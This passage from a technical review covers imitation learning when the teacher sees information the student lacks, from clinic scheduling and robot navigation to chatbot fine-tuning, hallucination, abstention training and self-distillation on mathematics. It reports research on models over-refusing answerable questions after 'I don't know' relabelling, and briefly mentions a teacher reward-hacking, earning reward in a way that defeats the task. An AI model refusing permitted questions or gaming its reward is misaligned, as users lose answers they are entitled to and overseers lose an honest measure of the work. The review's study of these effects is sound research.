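Hidden information can also do harm when it is about the future, which the student has no way to observe. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) simulates a clinic with four physicians and about 100 callers a session. Roughly a quarter of the callers are high-priority, and these tend to call late. A receptionist must assign each caller to a physician or refuse them an appointment. The penalty is 200 for refusing a high-priority patient and 50 for refusing a low-priority one, with a smaller penalty for assigning a patient to a physician other than the one they prefer.

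One student learned from the decisions of a teacher that knew all future callers. Another learned from a teacher that did not know them and instead sampled 30 possible futures at each call, then chose the action that did best on average. Neither student knew who would call later.

| | Teacher's average cost | Student's average cost | High-priority patients the student refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher knows all future callers | 1,299 | 2,137 | 15.0% |
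| Teacher plans over 30 possible futures | 1,647 | 1,679 | 6.0% |

The better teacher produced the worse student. A simplified case with the same penalties shows how this can happen. Suppose one appointment is left, a low-priority patient is on the phone, and there is a 30% chance that a high-priority patient will call later. Accepting carries an average penalty of 0.3 × 200 = 60 and refusing a penalty of 50, so refusing is better. But a teacher that knows the future accepts whenever no high-priority patient will call, which is 70% of the time. A student that copies the teacher's more frequent action therefore always accepts. It starts to refuse only when the chance of a high-priority call exceeds 50%, although refusing is better once that chance exceeds 25%. The teacher never demonstrates keeping an appointment free just in case, because it already knows whether a high-priority patient will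 call.

Interactive training with DAgger reduced the first student's cost by 8.5%, to 1,957, but the second student's by only 0.2%. The first student benefited because its own decisions led to crowded schedules that its teacher, which has foresight, would have avoided, and the teacher then showed it how to continue from there. Its cost was still 17% higher than the second student's. However, the second student's teacher, which plans over possible futures, needs much more computing time. Without interaction, collecting its decisions and training the student took about 24 hours, compared with half an hour for the teacher with foresight.

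### Using reward where copying fails

Weihs and colleagues' own remedy, ADVISOR, copies the teacher in situations where copying is possible and learns from reward elsewhere. Its training loss in a situation $s$ is

$$w(s)\cdot\text{imitation loss}+(1-w(s))\cdot\text{reward loss},\qquad w(s)=e^{-\alpha d(s)}$$

To find $d(s)$, the method trains an auxiliary policy purely to imitate the teacher from what the student can observe. The distance $d(s)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and this policy's. In Poisoned Doors with four doors, the auxiliary policy gives each of the three unlocked doors a probability of one third, while the teacher gives one of them a probability of 1, so the distance is $\ln 3$. With $\alpha=4$, the smallest value the researchers tried, the imitation weight is $3^{-4}$, or about 0.01. The weight is 1 where the auxiliary policy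 matches the teacher exactly.

ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1 in Poisoned Doors. Imitation alone earned −0.59, and reinforcement learning alone earned 0, the reward for trying the locked door and entering a wrong code. The lock had 59,049 possible codes, too many to find the right one by chance in the 300,000 training steps. ADVISOR presumably avoided this search by copying the code from the teacher once the student had chosen the locked door, since student and teacher should enter the same digits there. On the dark lava grid, ADVISOR earned 0.80, while the other methods, including other mixtures of imitation and reward, earned nothing.

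The gains were smaller in more realistic tasks. When the agent had to reach a given position in a simulated home, ADVISOR succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 79% for reinforcement learning and 77% for imitation. When the agent had to find a named kind of object, ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning alone, but its final success rate was slightly lower, at 30% compared with 32%.

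ADVISOR needs a reward during training, which many real tasks do not have. In its main form, it also needs a teacher that can label any situation the student gets into. Another weakness is that the weight on imitation depends only on the current situation. Suppose the teacher always enters a maze and then finds its way by markings that the student cannot see. Entering is easy to copy, so the weight at the entrance is close to 1 and the reward has almost no influence there, even if the student would do better to go around the maze.

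Where there is a reward, researchers can also dispense with the teacher and give the hidden information only to the critic.

### Putting a price on looking

Vuorio and colleagues designed their Bayesian method for cases with demonstrations but no reward signal. It first estimates which rewards would explain the expert's behaviour, given that the expert knew something the agent does not. In the problem with gold behind one door and a tiger behind the other, the demonstrations show that the expert wants the gold, but they contain no evidence about the penalty for listening because the expert never listens.

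The designer therefore has to supply that cost as a prior probability distribution over the reward for exploratory actions. The method computes a policy that weighs this cost against the agent's uncertainty about its situation. The resulting policy can listen first, even though no demonstration includes listening.

How well this works depends on the prior. In experiments where listening was not fully reliable, a prior that made listening nearly as attractive as the gold led the agent to listen many times and usually find the gold. When the two were equally attractive, some agents listened forever. When the prior made listening unattractive, agents listened less and met the tiger more often. In a larger maze, several intermediate values produced about the same behaviour as a hand-written reward, while the version without the prior chose its first door at random.

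The method also requires a simulator and a list of the situations where exploration is possible. In the experiments, the researchers supplied this list and the correct rule for inferring the hidden fact. In an unfamiliar task, a designer may not know which actions reveal information or which of those are safe.

### Teachers that the student can follow

The remaining remedies change the teacher. In *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024) train the teacher and student together and reduce the teacher's reward when its action probabilities differ from the student's. They also adjust the teacher's network directly to bring it closer to the student's predictions. Computing the student's actions would require a simulated camera image at every step, so another network predicts those actions from the teacher's observations.

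The doctor from the first section shows how the penalty can change a teacher's behavior. If she treats patients according to a test result that the student never sees, she earns 1 but loses 0.61 to the penalty, which is her average divergence from a student that prescribes antibiotics 70% of the time. This leaves 0.39. If she orders the test where the student can see the result, and then treats accordingly, she earns 0.90 with no penalty, because the student can copy her exactly. So at full penalty weight, she starts ordering tests. At a tenth of that weight, treating from the hidden result is worth 0.94, and the penalty alone would not persuade her to change.

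In one experiment, a drone had to fly between pillars. The teacher knew the distance to every pillar, and the student had a camera with a limited field of view. Teachers trained without the penalty had no reason to point the camera where they were flying, but those trained with it did. These are the students' success rates over three training runs:

| Training method | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
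| Behaviour cloning | 0.05 |
| DAgger | 0.08 |
| Best earlier method tested | 0.35 |
| New architecture, teacher ignores the student | 0.38 |
| New architecture, teacher adapts to the student | 0.46 |

All the teachers succeeded more than 98% of the time, so more than half of the gap remained. Most of the improvement over cloning came from the architecture, in which teacher and student share the final layer that chooses the action. Adapting the teacher added 0.08, less than the variation between runs without adaptation. The benefit of adaptation was clearer when a robot arm had to open a drawer without blocking its own camera. It raised success from 0.61 to 0.88, and the result ranged from 0.77 to 0.95 depending on the weight of the penalty.

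This approach does not work if the teacher is a human expert or a set of old recordings. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) also warns that changing the teacher's reward can prevent the teacher from learning the task or lead to reward hacking, where it earns reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

RAIL restricts what the teacher can use instead of changing the reward. Mammadov and colleagues train two encoders, one for the teacher's observations and one for the student's. The encoders learn to give matching outputs for the same moment and different outputs for different moments. Information that only the teacher observes cannot help the outputs match, so the encoders tend to discard it. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train a single policy on the teacher's encoding and later run it on the student's.

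In a task called Corners, the goal is in one of four corners, and only the teacher's observations show which one. A network used to predict the goal from the teacher's encoding was right 25.4% of the time, about the same as guessing, but it predicted the agent's position perfectly. The policy therefore had to learn to search the corners even while running on the teacher's observations.

The table shows how students performed in Corners, in the grid with obstacles (TunnelVision), in a three-dimensional navigation task (CollectHealth) and in a locomotion task with partly masked images (QuarterCheetah). The first three columns are success rates and the last is total reward.

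| Training method | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Reward plus a term for agreeing with the teacher | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.08 | −308 |
| Student-Informed Teacher Training | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 721 |
| RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Reward only, no teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

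The third row shows that adding a reward is not enough if the student must also agree with the teacher everywhere. That method did worse than training without a teacher in all four tasks. The comparison did not include ADVISOR, which is meant to avoid this conflict between earning reward and copying the teacher.

RAIL works only if the reward cannot alter the encoders. When it could, the teacher still succeeded almost every time in Corners and TunnelVision, but the student's success rate fell to 0.28 in Corners and 0.18 in TunnelVision. Hidden information helps the teacher earn reward, so training puts it back into the encoding unless something prevents this. The method also needs observations of the same moments from both points of view, which a simulator can easily provide. There is no proof that the student will always be able to follow the resulting policy.

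In the two simple grids, RAIL did no better than reinforcement learning without a teacher. It had an advantage in the two tasks with images, where it also learned faster than the other methods that trained through interaction. A teacher restricted to what the student can find out still benefits from compact, accurate observations, which were also the main advantage of the map in *Learning by Cheating*.

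## Chatbots fine-tuned on writers who know more than they do

To make a chatbot, developers start with a language model trained to predict the next word in a vast body of text. They then fine-tune it on example conversations, raising the probability of each word that a human writer chose for the reply. This is behaviour cloning with text as the action, and the writer is a teacher with information hidden from the model. She may have looked up the answer, known it from her job, or seen something on her screen that the model was not given.

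From 2021 onwards, several researchers argued that training a chatbot to imitate people who know more than it does teaches it to make things up. For example, customers might ask a delivery company when their parcels will arrive. Judging from their messages alone, each parcel has a 60% chance of arriving on Tuesday and a 40% chance of arriving on Wednesday. The employee whose chats serve as training data has the tracking page open, so she names the right day. In 2% of chats the page fails to load and she asks the customer for details. A chatbot that imitates her perfectly also asks in 2% of chats, although it never has the tracking page. In the rest it names Tuesday 60% of the time and Wednesday 40%, without hedging, as she did, but it is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

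By the imitation gap theorem, the clone learns the writer's average behaviour over the hidden information. It produces the same replies, equally often, as someone who guesses the hidden information at random, according to how likely it is given the message, and then replies as the writer would after seeing it. The clone's probabilities for "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" are correct as predictions of what the employee would write, but the customer reads only a single sentence that names one day with certainty.

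Adding the tracking page to the input would solve this case. But people generally draw on far more background than anyone records, and when developers leave something out, nothing alerts them and the clone guesses at what is missing.

A gap in reasoning power has the same effect, even if the writer and the model see the same text. Suppose the writer multiplies two-digit numbers in her head and uses a calculator only for longer ones. A model trained to imitate her that is worse at arithmetic will copy this habit and guess at 37 × 48, because it can't work out the product even though the question determines it. A model that is better at arithmetic will use the calculator when it doesn't need to.

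The same reversal happens with facts, as with the clone that orders a test again when it already has the result. A clone that knows more than the writer will ignore what it knows to reach her poorer answer, so it looks less capable than it is. One model can have both problems, on different subjects. Making the model more capable fixes neither, because the training still rewards matching the writer.

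John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a related account in a 2023 talk. As The Decoder reported, he compared a model's knowledge to a graph of facts, and fine-tuning to learning a function that operates on the graph. If every example contains an answer, the model learns to answer whether or not the graph contains the fact. Goldberg (2023) had wondered why developers needed reinforcement learning in addition to demonstrations, and took up the argument in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. On this account, whether "I don't know" is the right reply depends on what the model has stored, which the writer cannot see. The writer and the model each have information that the other lacks.

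### What models say about things they have never heard of

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested what happens when fine-tuning demands answers that a model does not have. (Researchers call a false statement that a model presents as fact a hallucination.) Their idea is that the model cannot easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, but can still reduce its training penalty by finding the one response that does best across all of them:

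$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_P\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal L(P,s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the label or reward for example $i$, $\mathcal L$ is the training penalty, and $P$ is a probability distribution over responses that does not depend on the question. The paper calls this a blind guess and predicts that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

The main experiments used Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. In the first, the model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model, before fine-tuning, gave the correct letter a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the correct answers to both familiar and unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half of the unfamiliar questions had the answer B and half had C. The models fine-tuned on these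 two sets both did well on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C.

The second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The researchers sampled 12 answers to each question before fine-tuning and counted the wrong ones to measure how unfamiliar the question was. They then trained three models.

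- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the label for unfamiliar questions, it increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" labels on randomly chosen questions, it abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

The third model shows that examples of abstaining have to coincide with gaps in the model's knowledge to work. The pattern also held in reinforcement learning, where the penalty for abstaining determined whether the model guessed.

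Reward models, which score answers for use in reinforcement learning, can acquire the same fault. Kang and colleagues trained two of them to judge biographies and plot summaries. The first learned from texts by GPT-3.5, a stronger model, and scored texts on unfamiliar subjects far too high. The second learned from texts by the same pretrained model it was built on. That model's statements about unfamiliar subjects are mostly false, so the second reward model learned to give low scores on those subjects. Chatbots trained with the second reward model made many fewer false statements than those trained with the first, and about as many true ones.

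These results support the argument about guessing but correct one detail. When a question is wholly unfamiliar, the model's guess comes from the labels on unfamiliar fine-tuning examples as well as from what it learned earlier. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not cover questions about which a model knows something but not enough, and many real questions are like this.

### Learning new facts at the expense of old ones

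A model fine-tuned on examples containing facts it lacks might simply learn them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how fast this happens, using Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

They first had to establish what the model knew. For each question they wrote ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen examples of similar questions with their answers. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as highly known if the most likely answer was correct with all ten prompts, maybe known if it was correct with only some, and weakly known if only sampled answers were ever correct. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. By this measure, 36% of the facts in their data were unknown.

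The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Further training taught it the remaining examples but lowered its accuracy on new questions. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of models fine-tuned on a single category and tested on facts outside the training data.

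| Fine-tuned on facts that were | All questions, at the peak | All questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, at the peak | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

The last row is striking because the model could answer the highly known questions reliably before fine-tuning. Across datasets with different mixtures, a straight line fitted the damage well:

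$$\text{accuracy}\approx 36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two numbers are the counts of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. For a dataset in which half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones should reduce accuracy by about 4.2 points. Accuracy actually fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

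Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at answering kinds of questions that were not in the training data. For example, learning where obscure places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers not grounded in its knowledge. But a habit of guessing does not obviously explain why the model would fail on questions it used to answer correctly.

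### A rival explanation for the damage

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compares three explanations for these hallucinations. The model may have copied the habit of always answering, it may have run out of capacity to store facts, or the new facts may have interfered with old ones that it represents in a similar way.

They worked mainly with Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, and first reproduced the damage. Accuracy on highly known facts outside the training data peaked at 93% and fell to 78% as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy stayed at about 96% when the training data contained only known facts.

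They then invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some names combined real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model had no basis for the answers in either case, and it eventually learned all of them. If the harm came from imitating a habit of answering without a basis, both kinds of name should have done equal harm. If it came from limited capacity, the harm should have grown with the number of facts, whatever the names. Instead, training on a million facts about places with realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points, while training on a million facts about random identifiers lowered it by at most 4.

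With 10,000 facts, Kaplan and colleagues also tried partly random names, made by replacing one or two pieces of a name with pieces of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each kind of name resembled those of real cities (1 means identical in direction).

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts, in points |
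|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name with two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name with one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Their explanation treats the model as a memory that pairs a vector $k$ for each place with a vector $u$ for its country. The score of country $y$ for a place depends on how well that place's vector retrieves $u_y$. One training step on a new place $j$ with country $a$ changes the score of $y$ for an old place $h$ by approximately

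$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u_j\rangle\,\langle k_j,\,k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, $\bar u_j$ is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece raises Greece's score for Milan because the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap. After enough such steps, Greece can overtake Italy, and the model starts giving the wrong country for Milan. A random identifier overlaps much less with Milan, so learning that it is in Greece does little harm. This account predicts which facts are most at risk, but not how many points a model will lose.

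To reduce the forgetting of known facts, Kaplan and colleagues saved a copy of the model after one pass through those facts, then penalised the model during further training when its output probabilities moved away from the copy's. They call this self-distillation, although the copy receives no extra text. The drop in performance on known facts shrank from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned 93% of the new facts. Penalising changes to the model's internal numbers worked much less well.

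In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on invented biographies, each giving a birth year, death year, university and subject of study. When all the training facts of one type were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Even a small amount of such data did marked harm, much more than the same amount mixed with known facts of the same type. The model also gave less attention to the person's name when answering, and the damage spread to questions with similar wording. These results fit both explanations. The spread to similarly worded questions resembles interference, and answering with less regard to the name resembles a blind guess, now applied to people the model did know about. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the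 errors.

So interference is the better explanation for the loss of old knowledge, at least in the models tested, and Gekhman and colleagues' results are no longer good evidence for a cloned habit of guessing. However, Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on questions that the model had previously answered correctly. The cloning argument is mainly about questions the model could never answer, and their experiments with invented places did not test whether it would guess or abstain on those. Kang and colleagues' experiments did, and their results still stand. The saved copy is unlikely to help with such questions, because it too learned from examples that always contain an answer.

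### Matching the labels to what the model knows

The cloning argument suggests removing the gap from the training data. *R-Tuning* (2023) set out the basic method, which is to find the examples that the model cannot answer and train it to refuse them. Meta used a version for its Llama 3 models, described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The developers took passages from the pretraining data, had the model write questions about them and sampled its answers. They used the results to encourage the model to answer only when it knew the answer and to refuse when unsure.

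Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers with "I don't know" in the half of a training set that the model did not already know. The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. That is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones per 100 questions, compared with 43 and 57 under the original labels. Longer training also no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered.

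Relabelling can cause a much larger loss of correct answers. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, report that it reduced correct answers on TriviaQA from 45.05% to 28.57%. They identify two causes. The first is that questions the model represents almost identically can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, so it learns to refuse one and answer the other. The second is that fine-tuning changes which questions the model can answer. In one test, brief training on material the model already knew improved its performance on 69% of the questions it had been getting wrong more than half the time. "I don't know" labels based on the original model would have taught it to refuse those questions. Their method reduces over-refusal by also measuring how certain the model is and by leaving out questions on which it is improving.

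A long reply can mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split each training reply into separate claims. For each claim that required factual knowledge, a stronger model wrote five questions, and the model about to be fine-tuned answered each of them twice. A claim counted as known if the model being tested gave a supporting answer to at least two questions and a contradicting answer to no more than two. About 79% of the factual claims met this test. The stronger model then rewrote each reply without the unknown claims, or replaced it with a refusal if too little remained.

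Qwen 3 4B was fine-tuned on either the original or the rewritten versions of 3,468 replies, then asked for biographies of 500 people. After training on the original replies, it refused 4 requests, and 36.0% of its claims were supported by the person's Wikipedia page. After training on the rewritten replies, it refused 252 requests, and 56.2% of the claims in its other answers were supported. The total number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Training the model on its own answers did not help, because those answers also contained false claims.

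Another experiment, by Becker and colleagues, is good evidence for the cloning account. They kept the prompts and the 302 refusals in the training data fixed and changed only whether the factual claims in the other 1,777 replies were known.

| Share of claims in training that were known | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
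| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same refusals taught the model to abstain, but only if it already knew the facts in the other training replies. Interference with old facts would not easily explain this, though the replies also differed somewhat in length and the test covered one model and one dataset. Half-known replies did almost as much harm as replies with no known facts.

Later stages of training can also teach a model to abstain. Becker and colleagues tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on the same 500 requests. The version trained only to copy example replies refused 9. After further training on comparisons between better and worse replies, the model refused 200, and after reinforcement learning it refused 229.

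Probing takes a lot of compute. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to classify one dataset of short questions. Becker and colleagues consider their method for long replies more useful for diagnosis than for preparing training data at scale. The labels also describe one model at one time, so a new model needs new labels.

Abstention also does not always carry over to new situations, although *R-Tuning* describes refusal as a general skill that transfers between tasks. In a later experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half the training prompts included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that abstention learned in one domain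 often fails in others, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it.

The cloned employee could have asked customers for the missing details as well as saying "I don't know", but relabelling the dataset adds no such questions. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a small model rewarded for declining unanswerable questions and for then giving a correct clarification. The model improved at both and still performed well on answerable questions.

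## Language models taught by a copy of themselves that has read the solution

The people whose writing trains a chatbot differ from the model in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference causes the harm. In self-distillation, the teacher and student are the same model at the start of training, and differ only in that the teacher's prompt contains extra text, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem.

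A capable enough student could work out that solution itself. It may learn to do that work, or to write as if it had already done it.

### A verdict on every token

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several attempts at each problem, checks the final answers and makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt gets the same credit, and if all the attempts fail, the model learns nothing from them.

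*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposed on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), which evaluates each token separately. "On-policy" means that the student trains on text it wrote itself.

1. The student receives the problem and writes an attempt, cut off at 1,024 tokens in the main experiments.
2. The teacher receives the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The training program then feeds it the student's attempt as if the teacher had written it. At each point, the teacher outputs a probability for every possible next token, but it writes nothing itself.
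3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's at the same point and adjusts the student to bring them closer. The teacher stays as it was before training.

Write $x$ for the problem, $h$ for the hidden text, $y$ for the attempt and $y_{<n}$ for the part of it before token $n$. With $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the student, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{n=1}^{|y|}D\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x,h,y_{<n}),\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)\right]$$

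Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the student from the teacher. The method combines the soft labels of generalized distillation with DAgger's labelling of the situations that the student itself reaches.

Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's predictions differed far more on stylistic tokens, such as the connectives in a chain of reasoning, than on mathematical ones, so they capped how much each possible token could add to the loss. Without the cap, performance got worse during training.

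*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method, SDPO (self-distillation policy optimization), that needs no reference solutions. The teacher instead sees feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message reporting that a program divided by zero on line 73. If another attempt at the same problem succeeded, the teacher sees that too. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's during training. In a programming experiment, this approach reached a best accuracy of 49.3%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher. A teacher that followed the student immediately reached 36.1% before training broke down.

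### The early gains

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested them on three sets of difficult competition problems (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three sets, with twelve attempts at each problem.

| Model | Before training | Trained to copy reference solutions | GRPO, best result | OPSD, after 100 steps | OPSD, best result |
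|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

The advantage over GRPO is clear only for the smallest model. Each test has only 30 problems, and choosing the best checkpoint from a training run inflates any method's score.

The saving in generated text was much larger. OPSD used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 each. OPSD's steps are not faster, though, because the teacher also has to process every attempt. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) cites a measurement on the 8B model in which an OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and a GRPO step 11.2. OPSD's advantage is that it needs fewer steps.

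SDPO did better still on other subjects. Across science questions and tool use, it scored 70.2% to GRPO's 66.6%. In chemistry, SDPO raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.8% to 80.0%, while GRPO raised it to 57.5%. On programming problems, SDPO scored 48.8% to GRPO's 41.2%, and it needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final accuracy. Part of this gain came from the content of the feedback rather than from scoring each token separately, because SDPO still beat GRPO when Hübotter and colleagues averaged its token scores into a single number per attempt, which is what GRPO uses.

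The answers also became less than a third as long on average. In one chemistry example, a model trained with GRPO wrote "Wait" 25 times in 5,549 tokens and chose the wrong option. The SDPO model chose the right option in 764 tokens, mostly by arguing that it fell in the typical range. Hübotter and colleagues interpreted the shorter answers as a sign of more efficient reasoning.

### The disappearance of doubt

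In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried the same method on mathematics. The answers again became shorter, but accuracy fell.

To find out why, they first looked at what a model writes when it can see the solution. They took DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, and 100 problems that it solved in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts. They counted occurrences of ten words that often express doubt: wait, hmm, perhaps, maybe, actually, alternatively, seems, might, likely and check.

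| Added to the prompt | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers written without the solution or 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. These are the results in per cent on AIME and two easier tests, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

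| Fine-tuned on | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Answers written without the solution | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Answers written with the solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

The guided answers leave out the search for a method, because a model that has the solution does not need to search. A model trained to copy them therefore sees no examples of searching. But the guided answers are also about six times shorter, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of removing the other missing text.

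A further experiment comes closer to doing so. Kim and colleagues trained the model with GRPO, where no teacher sees the solution, but penalised the ten words wherever they appeared, even in correct answers. GRPO computes an advantage $A_t$ for each token, which is positive if training should make the token more likely. For the ten words they replaced it with

$$\tilde A_t=\min(A_t,\,-0.5)$$

Answers became shorter and accuracy fell, as with self-distillation, so suppressing these words can do harm by itself. Accuracy fell less than under SDPO, perhaps because a model has many other ways to express doubt, or because a teacher that has seen the solution also discourages other useful steps.

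The damage in the main on-policy runs varied widely between models. With the full solution as hidden text, SDPO reduced the score on AIME 2024 by 40.7% of its original value for the DeepSeek model, 45.9% for Qwen3 1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3 8B. GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's score slightly, from 54.7 to 56.0. Showing the teacher only the final write-up reduced the harm, but the student still ended below its starting point.

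The students also became more certain of their next tokens. Entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell from 0.378 to 0.248 in the DeepSeek model, while GRPO raised it to 0.401. One problem shows the kind of error this can lead to. The task is to count the ways to fill a two-by-three grid with digits so that the rows, read as numbers, sum to 999 and the columns sum to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the two digits in each column must add up to 9, multiplied 10 × 10 × 10 and answered 1,000. It had written down the condition on the column numbers but did not apply it when counting. The model trained with GRPO applied that condition, checked its result against the example in the question and gave the correct answer, 45.

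Asking the teacher to reason in full and include as much uncertainty as possible helped only a little. With the solution still in view, the model wrote 31.4 words of doubt per answer instead of 8.8. Updating the teacher to match the student, even slowly, made matters worse, because a more confident student produces a more confident teacher, which then makes the student more confident still.

### Why chemistry gained and mathematics lost

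Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the training and test problems are. The 2,400 chemistry questions are of only six kinds, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same kinds. The programming set has 131 problems, used for both training and testing, although half of the checks on each program are held back for the test. The mathematics set has about 14,000 different problems, and the tests use new problems.

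They checked this by training Qwen3 8B on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 of the mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems with answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's. On unseen problems, SDPO lowered the student's score more when there were fewer training problems, and even with the full set the student scored below the original model.

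For a familiar kind of question, the student can learn the procedure that the solution would have followed, so doubt is mostly wasted effort. On an unfamiliar question, it has to try methods and notice when they fail. The experiment shows that a rising training score is poor evidence that the student has learned to reason without the solution. It does not prove that variety explains the gain in chemistry, because it varies only the number of problems, within mathematics.

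### What the teacher rewards

A short calculation shows why hesitation suffers in particular. At the start of training, teacher and student are the same model, so the gap between them on a token $v$ comes from the hidden text alone. Robert and Qader credit Shen and colleagues with identifying this gap as the pointwise mutual information between the token and the hidden text:

$$\log\frac{p_0(v\mid x,h,y_{<n})}{p_0(v\mid x,y_{<n})}=\log\frac{p_0(h\mid x,y_{<n},v)}{p_0(h\mid x,y_{<n})}$$

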